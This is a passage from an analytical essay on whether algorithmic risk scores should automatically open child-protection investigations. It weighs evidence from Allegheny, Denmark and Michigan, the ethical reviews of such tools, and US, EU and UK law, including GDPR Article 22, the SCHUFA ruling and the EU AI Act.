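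The same post argues that agencies could also use scores at later stages and "set a risk level that requires opening a case". Opening a case means continuing to work with a family after the investigation, so this goes further than using a score to start an investigation. The post does not propose a score that would make removal mandatory.

The overdose case is weaker support for letting a score trigger an investigation than it seems. A small child who has seen someone die of an overdose at home needs a visit whatever the records show. The screener misjudged the allegation, and a simple rule about overdoses in the home would have led to the same visit. The case of Kemy, a baby in Washington, D.C., who died of starvation and dehydration, is similar. Child Welfare Monitor writes that the agency had removed her older sister because of the mother's drug use, but had no policy that let it investigate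 Kemy's safety for that reason alone. Kemy's grandmother had called twice, though, so the agency could also have reached the baby by acting on those calls.

A Danish study offers better evidence that staff miss high-risk children. In *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*, Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024) describe a model that scores children from 1 to 10 when a municipality receives a notification, the Danish equivalent of a referral. Among past notifications that raised no concern at the time but ended in placement, 60% were in the top fifth of predicted risk. Because this figure covers only children who later entered care, it doesn't show how many other high-scoring children raised no concern and turned out to be fine.

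A rule would also treat families with the same record alike, in busy months and quiet ones. The Danish researchers found that children from better-off families were much less likely to enter care than other children with the same score. They caution that this may not be bias, because better-off families may have relatives and money that make it safer for a child to stay at home, and the model has no data on either. The same caution applies to the whole argument from consistency, because equal scores mean only that two families have similar records. If a caller reported a broken arm in one family and an untidy flat in the other, a rule that treats the families alike ignores the most important difference between them.

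Other advocates of prediction do not call for an automatic rule. FREOPP, which wants more states to adopt these models, writes that algorithms should not replace social workers. It says the federal Administration for Children and Families made the same point repeatedly in a March 2026 brief on predictive models. But FREOPP also praises Allegheny, where a high score already makes an investigation the default, so it evidently thinks a tool can support staff while putting considerable pressure on them.

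### What an allegation adds to a forecast

An investigation normally looks into a claim about one family, such as whether this father burned this child, but a risk score is based on how other children with similar records fared. The Danish model, like the western county's, does not use what the current notification alleges. Villumsen and colleagues write that this makes it impossible to base a decision on the model alone. That is too strong, since a municipality could easily attach an automatic rule to the score, but it would then be deciding based on the family's past without considering the new allegation.

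It is tempting to say that an allegation is simply better evidence. That isn't always true, as an invented example shows. Bayes' rule combines what an agency knew before a call with what the call adds:

odds of danger after the call = odds before the call × strength of the new evidence

The strength of a call as evidence of danger depends on how much more likely people are to make one about a child in danger than about a safe child.

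| Invented example | Family A | Family B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Long | None |
| Chance of danger before the call | 20% (odds of 1 to 4) | 1% (odds of 1 to 99) |
| The call | A vague complaint, equally common about safe children | A fresh burn with an implausible explanation, 25 times as common among children in danger |
| Chance of danger after the call | 20% | 20% (odds of 25 to 99) |

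If probability were all that mattered, the agency should treat these two families alike. Many people would still find the visit to family B easier to justify, and they have some good reasons.

An investigator can check the burn by having a doctor examine it, asking the child, who may be able to explain it, and comparing the father's story with the injury. In family A there is no particular event to ask about, so the investigator has to ask about the family's life in general. Investigations already tend to be broad. The sociologist Kelley Fong, who observed them in Connecticut, describes several home visits per family and questions about many areas of private life. Without an allegation, it is hard for the investigator to know when to stop, or for a parent to show that the suspicion was mistaken.

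A teacher's report also depends more on what actually happened than a risk score does. The teacher would probably have had nothing to report if the child in family B had never been hurt, but most of family A's record would be the same even if the parents had been model parents for the past three years. Those parents can do little now to avoid the next visit. Their risk score stays high from one call to the next, so they may go through a false alarm every time a neighbour complains.

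These reasons look much weaker from the child's side, because a child in danger in family A is in as much danger as one in family B. Courts should demand evidence about the individual before they punish anyone, but an investigation is how an agency gets that evidence, so the agency can't require proof before it starts. This is the best reply that defenders of triggers have, and its strength depends on how much an investigation harms a family that has done nothing wrong.

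Governments inspect people and businesses without suspecting them of anything. Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, approve of a model that selects independent fostering agencies in England for inspection. But a fostering agency has chosen regulated work and expects inspections, whereas parents have not chosen to be regulated and investigators would be inspecting their home.

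### Callers make predictions too

Someone who defends letting a risk score trigger an investigation can also point out that people who call in reports are guessing. A teacher who reports a withdrawn child with bruises is relying on what such signs have meant in other children, which is an informal kind of statistical reasoning.

Callers are inconsistent about which children they report. In *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*, Baron, Baum and colleagues (2026) linked Michigan school records to child-protection reports from 2017 to 2024. At some schools almost no pupils were reported between kindergarten and fifth grade, and at others more than half were. The researchers followed pupils who changed schools to separate the schools' reporting practices from the pupils' own risk, and estimate that those practices explain about 40% of the variation. A child's chance of an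 investigation therefore depends partly on their school, which is no better a reason to investigate a family than an old jail record.

In the same study, Baron, Baum and colleagues built a model to separate a school's skill at recognising danger from its willingness to report. Skill explained more than twice as much of the variation as willingness, and schools that reported more tended to be better at spotting high-risk children. In their simulations, better detection brought large benefits, while policies to reduce or equalise reporting rates generally left more high-risk children unreported. These simulations depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that teachers' reports carry information and that training could improve them.

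A report is weaker evidence when the law pressures people to make one. After a sexual abuse scandal, Pennsylvania widened its reporting rules. According to ProPublica's *How Mandatory Reporting Punishes Poor Families* (2023), thousands more investigations followed, but the number of children identified as likely victims did not rise. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a call is good evidence, or that more investigations will find more abused children.

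Callers and models both make fallible predictions, but from different information. In the example above, an agency that used only the record would miss family B, and one that used only the call would ignore what it knew about family A. This is a strong argument for letting staff see a score, but it counts against letting the score trigger an investigation regardless of what the caller said.

### Consent and stigma

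Parents gave much of the information these models use to someone else for another purpose. A mother tells a public clinic about her depression because she wants treatment, and it may be the only clinic she can afford. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), a review that Allegheny County commissioned for its screening tool, accepts that meaningful consent for such uses is difficult and perhaps impossible to obtain.

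Dare and Gambrill defend the tool largely because it runs only after someone has called about a family. The call gives the county some reason to look into that family and limits the number of families whose records it opens. Screeners were also already allowed to look up the same records by hand. If a county scored every child at birth, they write, it would have no independent reason to set aside the usual expectation of consent.

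This defence works fairly well for an advisory score, which speeds up work that a diligent screener could have done. It is weaker for an automatic trigger, because an old treatment record could then help cause a visit that no person decided to make. Requiring a call first is also a weak safeguard if the call's content doesn't matter, because a malicious call would meet the requirement too.

The records also cover people other than the parents. Allegheny's tool uses data on everyone named in the referral, so a grandfather's history may count against a child's mother. Dare and Gambrill think the call justifies this too, but they ask the county for rules on how staff use information about people who are not the main concern.

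Dare and Gambrill favour the tool in their review, but they take stigma seriously. A high-risk label can burden people for something they may never do. It often falls on groups that already face stigma, and it may increase the risk of harm. Dare and Gambrill recommend that the county limit who sees the scores and train staff not to treat high-scoring parents as if they had already hurt a child.

Allegheny follows this advice by hiding the score from the investigator, but an automatic trigger would partly undo that protection. An investigator who is sent a trivial allegation can guess that the family scored high, and if nobody reported the family, she can be certain. Veale found the same problem with offers of help. If only families above a certain score can get a service, anyone who knows that a family receives it also knows that the family scored above the cutoff. Some parents may refuse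 the help for that reason.

### What an investigation does to a family

For a long time there was little good evidence on the effects of investigations, because agencies investigate the families that worry them most. If those families do badly afterwards, the investigation may have harmed them, or they may have been in more trouble to begin with. Campbell, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *Household, family, and child risk factors after an investigation*, found no link between an investigation and relative improvement in common risk factors that a family could change. A blog post apparently about the same study, Overlawyered's *Child abuse investigations* (2010), also reports that mothers in the investigated households had worse symptoms of depression. Neither finding shows what the investigations caused. Russell, Kerwin and Halverson, in *Is child protective services effective?*, note that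 several studies found little connection between agency involvement and better outcomes, and that the way agencies select families makes this evidence hard to interpret.

Allegheny's default has made a better comparison possible. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compare children just above the threshold for a default investigation with children just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that the county investigated more of the first, so a sudden difference at the threshold is probably due to the investigations. This method is called regression discontinuity. Staff overrode some defaults and investigated some families below the threshold, and researchers usually allow for this with a simple division:

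effect of an investigation = change in the outcome at the threshold ÷ change in the share investigated at the threshold

In an invented example, the share investigated rises from 50% to 70% at the threshold, and the share of children with an injury falls by 1.2 percentage points. Each extra investigation then lowers the chance of an injury by 6 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 0.2).

The study also estimated a fall of six percentage points in the share of children treated for an injury in the two months after a referral, according to passages quoted by Williams (2025), a critic of child protection services. Independent Women's *Ignore progressives child welfare probes work* (2025), an opinion article in favour of investigations, gives the fall as 33%. The study counted injuries through claims to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Check-ups rose by 28% and vaccinations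 by 30%. If both injury figures describe the same estimate, about 18% of similar children would have been treated for an injury without an investigation, and the county had to investigate about 17 children to prevent one from needing such treatment.

This is the best evidence in favour of a default, because it concerns children whom the county investigated only because of the score. Some injuries may have gone unrecorded, though, since a Medicaid claim records an injury only if somebody takes the child to a doctor, and a parent under investigation may not want a doctor to see a bruise. The extra check-ups make that less likely, but a parent could keep a planned appointment and still avoid the emergency room.

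The benefit also seems to have lasted only about 60 days, while the investigation was probably still open. The researchers suggest that parents take more care while a social worker could visit unannounced and remove the child. Two safer months matter a great deal to a baby, so Williams goes too far in concluding that child protection services fail to prevent abuse. But if the benefit comes from parents being watched, it will probably end when the caseworker closes the case.

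The study leaves out the families who matter most for an automatic trigger in Allegheny, the high-scoring ones whom supervisors now screen out despite the default. A trigger would add investigations of these families. Since nobody investigated them, a comparison at the threshold can't show whether an investigation would have helped. The study also leaves out families whom nobody has reported.

Investigations also led to more parents going to jail. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey take this as a sign that investigators uncover crime in the home. Jailing some of those parents may have protected a child. But the audited version of Allegheny's tool used past jail records, so a jail stay that resulted from one investigation could help cause the next.

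An investigation can also lead to further intervention. *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents* (Grimon, 2026) compares similar families who were treated differently because some investigators intervene more readily than others. Interventions led more mothers to enrol in mental health and addiction treatment for about a year, even when nobody required them to. Earnings and employment did not change. In borderline cases, an intervention could keep a family involved with social services for years. An earlier version (Grimon, 2023) found that removing children led to more repeat involvement with child welfare and, in the short run, to more parents in jail.

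More treatment is probably good for these mothers and their children, but it could raise their risk scores in a county whose model counts behavioural health records. A mother who responds to an investigation by getting help could then be more likely to face another one.

Removal may help a child even when it harms a parent. Baron and Gross (2022), in *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?*, found that placement in Michigan reduced later arrests, convictions and imprisonment among children whose cases were close calls. That benefit counts towards B, the benefit of a warranted investigation, though only a small share of investigations end in removal. Harm to parents should count too, because an agency that considers only children's outcomes will underestimate the harm of a needless investigation. *The Hidden Pain of Family Policing* (2025), a law review article, catalogues emotional, mental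 and physical harms to parents from the first surveillance onwards. It argues that the law ignores these harms because of a false belief that some parents are "bad" and deserve punishment. The article draws on parents' own accounts, which cannot show how common each harm is.

### What the ethical reviews concluded

Four reviews have examined predictive models in child welfare, and none of them recommends an investigation that starts automatically.

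| Review | Use of the model | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dare and Gambrill | Screening reported families in Allegheny | Justifiable if the response is supportive, staff are well trained, services work, and the county monitors and funds the tool properly |
| Veale | Offering help to parents of newborns in Allegheny | Its voluntary nature is a strength, and the county should pledge never to start investigations with the score |
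| Leslie and colleagues | Machine learning in English children's social care | Possible in principle, but the system is not ready for models that affect individuals |
| Villumsen and colleagues | Advising Danish social workers | Only as support for human judgement, and only after a randomised trial |

Dare and Gambrill come closest to accepting that a score could trigger an investigation. They mention mandated home visits as a possible response to high scores and treat them as a safeguard, because an experienced worker can then judge the family in person. In reply to a comparison with policing, they argue that stopping young Black men because of earlier stops does nothing to reduce future stops, while a home visit lets the worker find out how much risk there really is and offer help.

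That reply assumes the visit is supportive rather than punitive, which is one of their own conditions. This assumption is harder to believe now that Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey have found that investigations put more parents in jail.

Dare and Gambrill insist that a county compare a tool's errors with those of realistic alternatives. When they wrote in 2017, the main alternative was staff working without a score, and they considered models more accurate. An automatic trigger should now be compared with staff who can see the score, and simulations by Grimon and Mills suggest that such staff do at least as well as the score alone. The 2017 comparison therefore gives little support to an automatic trigger today.

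Another condition comes from the World Health Organization's principles for medical screening, which require a treatment for the disease that doctors are screening for. Better prediction is of little use if the services that follow don't work. In Allegheny's second evaluation, only about half of the high-risk children whom the county investigated were accepted for services, and the others received only the investigation.

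Leslie and colleagues reviewed the literature for What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research body, and held a roundtable with 31 participants and a workshop with 10 family members. A former social worker told them that needless investigations damage families' trust and discourage them from asking for help. Another participant, a public servant, said social workers had ignored one tool's risk scores but valued its other information, such as school attendance, which they could discuss with the family.

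The English reviewers also object that features of poverty can predict maltreatment without causing it. The more recent evidence that poverty does raise the risk weakens this objection, but it doesn't justify letting a score start an investigation, because an investigation does not make a family less poor. The reviewers suggested instead using the data to study why families need social care. They based their judgement on conditions in England in 2020, and an organisation with better data and training might now meet their standard.

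Using a score is easier to defend in Denmark, because the score doesn't determine whether anyone looks into a notification. A municipality must check every notification for signs of acute danger within 24 hours and then make a broader assessment. Villumsen and colleagues want the score to be visible in meetings with the family, next to a list of the facts behind it and how much each one raised or lowered it. Parents could then point out errors in the records. The researchers would mark the score as unreliable, or not calculate one, if the municipality had little data on a child. Uncertainty about whether the law allows such a model has held up their planned trial.

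Trials also raise a moral problem, as New Zealand's minister thought. Allegheny planned to offer intensive support to the families of 240 high-scoring babies a year, and only ordinary services to a comparison group of another 110. Veale suggested that the county could instead compare the supported families with those of babies born at hospitals that did not yet have the programme. The county would then not have to withhold help from a family who could have had it, though the families at other hospitals might differ in ways that distort the result.

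### Offers, assessments and investigations

Veale's distinction between voluntary and coercive responses is the most useful in the four reviews. An investigation uses the power of the state against a private citizen, even if an algorithm only partly informed the decision to open it. An offer of help needs much less justification, because a family can refuse it if the model is wrong about them.

But the family must be free to refuse the offer. Human Rights Watch describes a mother, Adaline, who had grown up in foster care. The agency believed she could not look after her children around the clock because she used marijuana. She agreed to six months of follow-up, weekly drug tests and parenting classes only because she was afraid of losing her children. A data-driven offer puts similar pressure on a family if refusing can lead to a police inquiry, as it can in South Korea.

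Even a genuine offer of help brings a family closer to the authorities, so Veale recommends that Allegheny monitor whether scored families come under more surveillance than others. Veale also recommends a second route into the programme, based on a health worker's judgement. A model is likely to miss a family that has just moved to the county and has no records there.

An assessment falls between an offer of help and an investigation. Parents who know that an assessment can turn into an investigation may experience it in much the same way. A score is a better reason for an assessment than for an investigation only if the agency keeps the two separate, for instance by requiring a new and specific concern before moving a family from assessment to investigation.

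Whether anyone has reported the family matters too, mainly because a report usually gives the agency something to check. If a teacher describes unexplained bruises, a high score can reasonably tip a close decision towards a visit. But a neighbour's complaint about noise is not an allegation of maltreatment, even if the family scores 20.

Fixed rules, such as those based on missed check-ups or an earlier court ruling, also give the agency something specific to raise with a family that nobody has reported. With a predictive score, an official could tell the parents only that families with similar records had often had problems, and the parents could not show that their family was different without letting the official look at everything.

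Investigating a family because of a prediction could also damage trust in the agency. Jill Duerr Berrick argues in *Child Welfare’s Legitimacy Crisis* (2026) that an agency's authority depends on public confidence that its interventions are justified and its decisions fair, and that people who trust public authorities are more willing to accept their decisions. An agency relies on neighbours to report concerns and on parents to let caseworkers in, so it has practical as well as moral reasons to maintain that trust.

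An agency can avoid singling families out by offering the same help to everyone. Allegheny's original plan included a community health worker in the maternity hospital who would tell all new mothers about the available services. This doesn't require a risk score, and accepting the offer reveals nothing about a mother's past. But most of the agency's effort would go to families who would have managed without help, and the parents it most wants to reach may be the ones who decline.

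## Does the law allow a score to open an investigation?

Very few laws mention risk scores in child protection. Whether a score may automatically open an investigation therefore usually depends on broader rules about which reports an agency may investigate, when a caseworker may enter a home, and how much of a decision a government may leave to a computer. Courts have applied few of these rules to child-protection scores.

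### What US statutes let an agency investigate

The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act sets minimum terms that states accept in return for federal grants. It defines abuse or neglect as, at a minimum, a recent act or failure to act by a parent or caretaker that causes serious harm or creates an imminent risk of it. States must also have procedures to screen reports and investigate them promptly, but a high risk score calculated from old records is not a report or a recent act.

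The same federal law requires caseworkers to tell the person they are investigating, at first contact, what the allegations are. A caseworker sent because of a score would have to describe the caller's allegation, however weak it was, and would have no allegation to describe if nobody had reported the family.

State statutes are more detailed, and they can require an investigation when the score is low or forbid one when it is high. Grimon and Mills describe two examples that the Colorado county used to train its staff. A child with no agency history may have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably have a high score, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation would not legally amount to abuse or neglect. The trial could not include a group in which the score alone decided, because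 following the score would have broken the law in both cases.

Some state laws take a family's history into account. In the western county, state law lets a referral go to a screening team if, for example, the household has had three or more assessments in the past year, or if an adult there has been convicted of child abuse or a violent crime. Several people then look more closely at the referral and have to apply the legal definition to the allegation.

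Haim and Vaithianathan think current US law is unlikely to prevent an agency from giving a score more weight, as long as the agency does not screen on the score alone. They suggest that a county could investigate every high-risk referral by default and let the team override this with reasons. They also argue that a score may reflect legal standards indirectly, because it predicts removal, and a removal decision involves a fuller look at the facts and the law. That argument is weak for an individual call, because a later removal doesn't show that the current allegation met the legal definition.

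An agency can solve much of this problem by having a person first confirm that the allegation, if true, would be maltreatment. A score can then help decide which eligible referrals to investigate. Allegheny's default works roughly this way, because it covers only referrals that the county may screen out. An automatic trigger could do the same after a report, but only if a person or system checked the allegation first.

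An agency would normally need a new statute or other clear legal authority to let a score open an investigation into a family nobody has reported. Birth match programmes show that legislatures are willing to grant that authority, at least for a narrow group of parents with a court ruling or serious finding against them. No US state appears to have passed a similar law for a predictive score.

### What happens at the door

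A risk score that triggers an investigation can send a caseworker to a family's home, but it doesn't give her a legal right to enter. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and most federal appeals courts that have considered the question apply it to caseworkers much as they do to the police. A caseworker therefore needs the parent's consent, a court order or an emergency to go inside.

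If the parent refuses a home visit, the agency has to persuade a judge to order one. In a 2021 Philadelphia case that began with an anonymous tip, Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled that a judge may do so only on probable cause. The agency must present specific facts that make it fairly likely that abuse or neglect has occurred and that the home contains evidence of it. This ruling binds Allegheny County. A score of 20 alone would probably not be enough, because it estimates the chance of placement over two years, not what an investigator would find in the house today. No court appears to have decided whether a score could count as one fact among several.

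A defender of triggers could cite two older US Supreme Court decisions, though both involved lower stakes than a child-protection investigation. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the court allowed warrants for housing inspections, which cover things like wiring and drains, based on general standards such as the time since the last inspection, without suspicion about the particular home. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), it let New York stop a mother's welfare benefits after she refused a caseworker's visit, but she risked only those benefits. A parent who lets in a child-protection investigator may lose a child, so it is hard to treat the visit as a routine inspection.

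In practice few cases reach a judge, because most parents let caseworkers in. ProPublica reported in 2022 that New York City's caseworkers inspected more than 50,000 homes a year and obtained fewer than a hundred court orders to enter. Many parents don't know they can refuse, or are afraid to. A score that triggered investigations would therefore lead to many home searches that no court had approved, even though it gave caseworkers no new powers.

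The law on interviewing children is less clear. In 2009 the federal appeals court for the western states held that a caseworker and a deputy sheriff in Oregon had violated a nine-year-old girl's rights by questioning her at school for about two hours without a warrant, a court order, parental consent or an emergency. The US Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2011 because the case had become moot, without deciding what the Constitution requires. Other appeals courts have used different tests, so an agency that sent investigators to schools because of a score would have to defend the practice under whichever test applied locally.

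### Due process and disability

The Constitution also requires fair procedures before a government takes away a person's liberty or property. This requirement usually does not apply to an investigation alone. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the right to family integrity does not include a right to be free from child-abuse investigations. Parents have stronger procedural rights later, when the agency wants to remove a child or put a parent on a register that can lead to the loss of a job.

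The law sets limits even at the investigation stage. In *Doe v. Heck* (2003), another appeals court found that Wisconsin caseworkers had violated parents' rights by treating them as suspected abusers and threatening to remove their children without evidence that supported a reasonable suspicion. A score might meet that test if the court accepted statistics about other families as evidence about the family being scored. Courts have been wary of such evidence in criminal cases. Wisconsin's supreme court decided in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may consider a risk score at sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence. Sentencing is much more serious than opening an investigation, so the ruling is only a hint of how a court might reason.

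Disability law probably offers the most direct challenge to what a score includes. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers state and local governments, and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers agencies that receive federal money, as child-protection agencies do. ADA regulations let a public body impose safety requirements based on actual risks, but not on speculation, stereotypes or generalisations about disabled people. A 2024 rule under section 504 applies similar principles to child welfare, including investigations. Texas and other states challenged that rule in court the same year.

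A model that raises a parent's score because of a treatment record generalises about people with such records, and this is the basis of the disability complaint against Allegheny. The county could reply that the score only starts an inquiry, in which an investigator assesses the parent as an individual. This defence is better for an advisory score than for a trigger, because a trigger causes the parent to be investigated before anyone has assessed them individually. No published ruling settles whether the defence would succeed.

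Racial disparities are harder to challenge under federal law. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue a federally funded agency under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act only for intentional discrimination, not for a policy's unequal effects. In December 2025 the Justice Department also withdrew its Title VI rules against unequal effects. Researchers expect a rule based on Allegheny's score alone to widen the racial gap, but that would be weak grounds for a federal lawsuit, though state law may offer stronger ones.

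### US rules on government AI

The main federal rules on government AI do not bind the states and counties that run child protection. M-25-21, a White House memorandum of April 2025, governs how federal agencies manage "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum replaced one from 2024, also limited to federal agencies, that had explicitly listed risk assessments about child protection among the uses that affect people's rights.

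State rules are patchy, and laws like Connecticut's and Kentucky's do not prohibit agencies from using a score to trigger an investigation. Connecticut, where the state government runs child protection directly, passed a law in 2023 that requires reviews of state agencies' AI systems for unlawful discrimination. Kentucky passed a law in 2025 that requires state bodies to disclose when they use AI to make decisions about individuals. Colorado's better-known AI act of 2024 was written mainly for businesses, and the legislature postponed its start from February 2026.

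A December 2025 executive order directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws and to draft legislation that would override many of them. The order exempted state rules on state governments' own use of AI from that legislation. A state therefore seems free to ban its child-protection agency from letting a risk score open an investigation automatically.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

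Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person never objects.

The case, usually called SCHUFA, concerned a woman whose loan application failed after the German credit agency of that name gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it made no decision because its customers decided whom to lend to. The lender could not have explained the score.

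The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. How staff use a tool therefore matters more than how the agency describes it.

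In the Colorado trial, a child's score had almost no connection with whether staff investigated, so a similar tool in Europe would very probably fall outside Article 22. Allegheny's default is a harder case because staff followed it in 82% of high-risk cases, which is high but not "almost all". The parents' lawyer could argue that the score clearly determines the result. The county's lawyer could answer that staff investigated many such children before the tool existed, and that their overrides show real human judgement.

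Under the SCHUFA test, the same software could change from lawful advice into a prohibited automated decision if staff follow a default more and more closely, even if nobody changes the rule. An agency that wanted to stay outside Article 22 would have to monitor how often staff override the score and check that supervisors who agree with it have looked at the case.

Article 22 of the GDPR has three exceptions. One, for decisions necessary for a contract, is irrelevant here. Another is explicit consent, which a parent facing a child-protection agency could hardly give freely. That leaves decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. According to the CJEU, these safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to challenge the decision. If the agency visited unannounced, parents could fully use those rights only afterwards.

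Health records need further justification. An automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a law proportionate to its aim. Protecting children would surely count as a substantial public interest, but the government would still have to show that the model needed records of, for example, a mother's treatment for depression. That would be difficult if removing such records barely changed the model's accuracy, as the auditors of Allegheny's tool found.

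A GDPR recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself, adds that such automated measures "should not concern a child". In their 2018 guidelines, European data-protection authorities accept that an automated decision about a child may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect the child's welfare, so they do not read the recital as an absolute ban. A government could use this exception to defend letting a score open an investigation automatically, but it would have to explain why a person couldn't look at the case first.

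### Is opening an investigation a significant effect?

Article 22 applies only if the investigation has a legal or similarly significant effect. An investigation can bring strangers into the home, lead officials to question a child and leave a lasting record, which seems at least as serious for a family as being refused a loan. A government could argue that this is not enough, because parents keep all their rights during the investigation. But the EU court gave "decision" a broad meaning and refused to treat the credit score as only a preparatory step. The better argument is that Article 22 applies, though this is not settled because the court has not ruled on a child-protection investigation.

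The closest ruling comes from the Netherlands and concerns SyRI, a system that combined records from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A high-risk result led to a report that could prompt an investigation. Officials kept the report in a register for up to two years and did not automatically notify the people concerned.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that a risk report from SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting welfare fraud, significantly affected a person's private life, even though it imposed no penalty and did not always lead to an investigation. The court did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22 of the GDPR, but it struck down the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The government had kept the model and its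 indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into private life. The government did not appeal.

The ruling doesn't mean that every child-protection flag is unlawful, because protecting a child from serious harm is a stronger reason to interfere with private life than recovering benefits. But it suggests that a secret model would be hard to defend in court, especially one that scans families nobody has reported. A published matching rule would be easier to defend, because a court could see why the system flagged a family.

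### The United Kingdom since 2025

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether human involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how much the decision relied on profiling, which includes risk scoring.

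In the UK, organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. Without explicit consent, a public body can use such data in a solely automated decision only if the law requires or authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest. Most useful child-protection models would probably use some health data, so for them the UK's rule is not much looser than the EU's.

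In England, an investigation must satisfy child-protection law as well as data law. Section 47 of the Children Act 1989 requires "reasonable cause to suspect" significant harm, including likely future harm, so a score is more relevant there than under many US statutes. But Parliament assigned that judgment to the council, and no court has decided whether software can make it on the council's behalf.

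English courts check whether a council had good enough reasons to open an enquiry. In 2013 the High Court ruled that the London borough of Haringey had acted unlawfully when it opened a section 47 enquiry into a family after an anonymous referral. The council had not properly established that the case met the threshold, and it had sought information about the family without a lawful basis. A council that opened an enquiry because of a score alone would risk a similar ruling.

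The UK Supreme Court has also limited data-sharing about families nobody suspects. Scotland planned to give every child a "named person", such as a teacher or health visitor, who would receive information about the child's wellbeing from other public bodies. In *Christian Institute v Lord Advocate* (2016), the court accepted the aim but blocked the information-sharing rules because they were too unclear and lacked safeguards against disproportionate interference with family life. A programme that scored every child from linked records would need much more precise legislation than the Scottish rules.

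### How the EU AI Act classifies these tools

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses and does not include child-protection screening by name. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the listed categories in detail, and two of them are close to child-protection screening.

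One high-risk category covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The draft gives social assistance, housing support and childcare as examples of services, and treats a tool that rations home-care hours as high-risk. By that reasoning, a European version of Allegheny's Hello Baby programme would be high-risk too, because it rations intensive support by score. An investigation is much harder to fit into this category, because it isn't a benefit or service in the ordinary sense.

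The other category covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only when they are used by law enforcement bodies or on their behalf. The draft gives the example of a domestic violence tool that draws on police reports and social services records. According to the draft, a faulty tool of this kind could lead to more surveillance and needless welfare checks. This category would apparently not apply if a social work agency ran the same software to open an administrative inquiry.

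Oddly, offering a family scarce help it can refuse could carry heavier duties than opening an investigation it can't. The final guidelines may deal with this. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, an article from the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, but regulators will use them as a starting point.

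Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a tool from these categories. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems, but that this involvement doesn't affect which systems are high-risk. The Act exempts some minor supporting tools, but the European Commission states that the exemption is never available for tools that profile individuals, as any family risk score does. An advisory score and an automatic trigger would therefore be in the same class. A matching rule written entirely by people, such as one that flags every child with no vaccinations, is probably not an AI system under the Act.

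Agencies have more time to prepare because an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* dates that law to July 2026. For the uses in Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though the original Act gave public authorities a final deadline of August 2030.

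One part of the Act, the ban on "social scoring", has applied since February 2025. It covers rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reports that the ban covers social welfare agencies that use unrelated personal data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices give an example much like Gladsaxe's plan. In it, an authority scores families on facts such as parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in other parts of life, singles some out for inspection, and removes children even over minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments.

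That example includes removals, so it doesn't show that a score which only starts an inquiry would be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that scoring for a clearly defined purpose within one sector is allowed if it complies with other laws. On this reading, a model based on past abuse reports would be fairly safe from the ban, but adding traffic fines and unpaid bills would make the ban much more likely to apply.

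### The four levels under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to the four levels of automation. "Open" means no court appears to have decided the point for a child-protection score.

| Rules | 1. Shown as advice | 2. Default | 3. Trigger after a report | 4. Trigger without a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US screening statutes | Lawful | Lawful where staff may choose and the allegation qualifies | Open; the allegation must still qualify | Needs specific legal authority |
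| US Fourth Amendment | Settled in most courts: entry needs consent, a court order or an emergency | Same | Same; open whether a score can support an order | Same, with no allegation to support an order |
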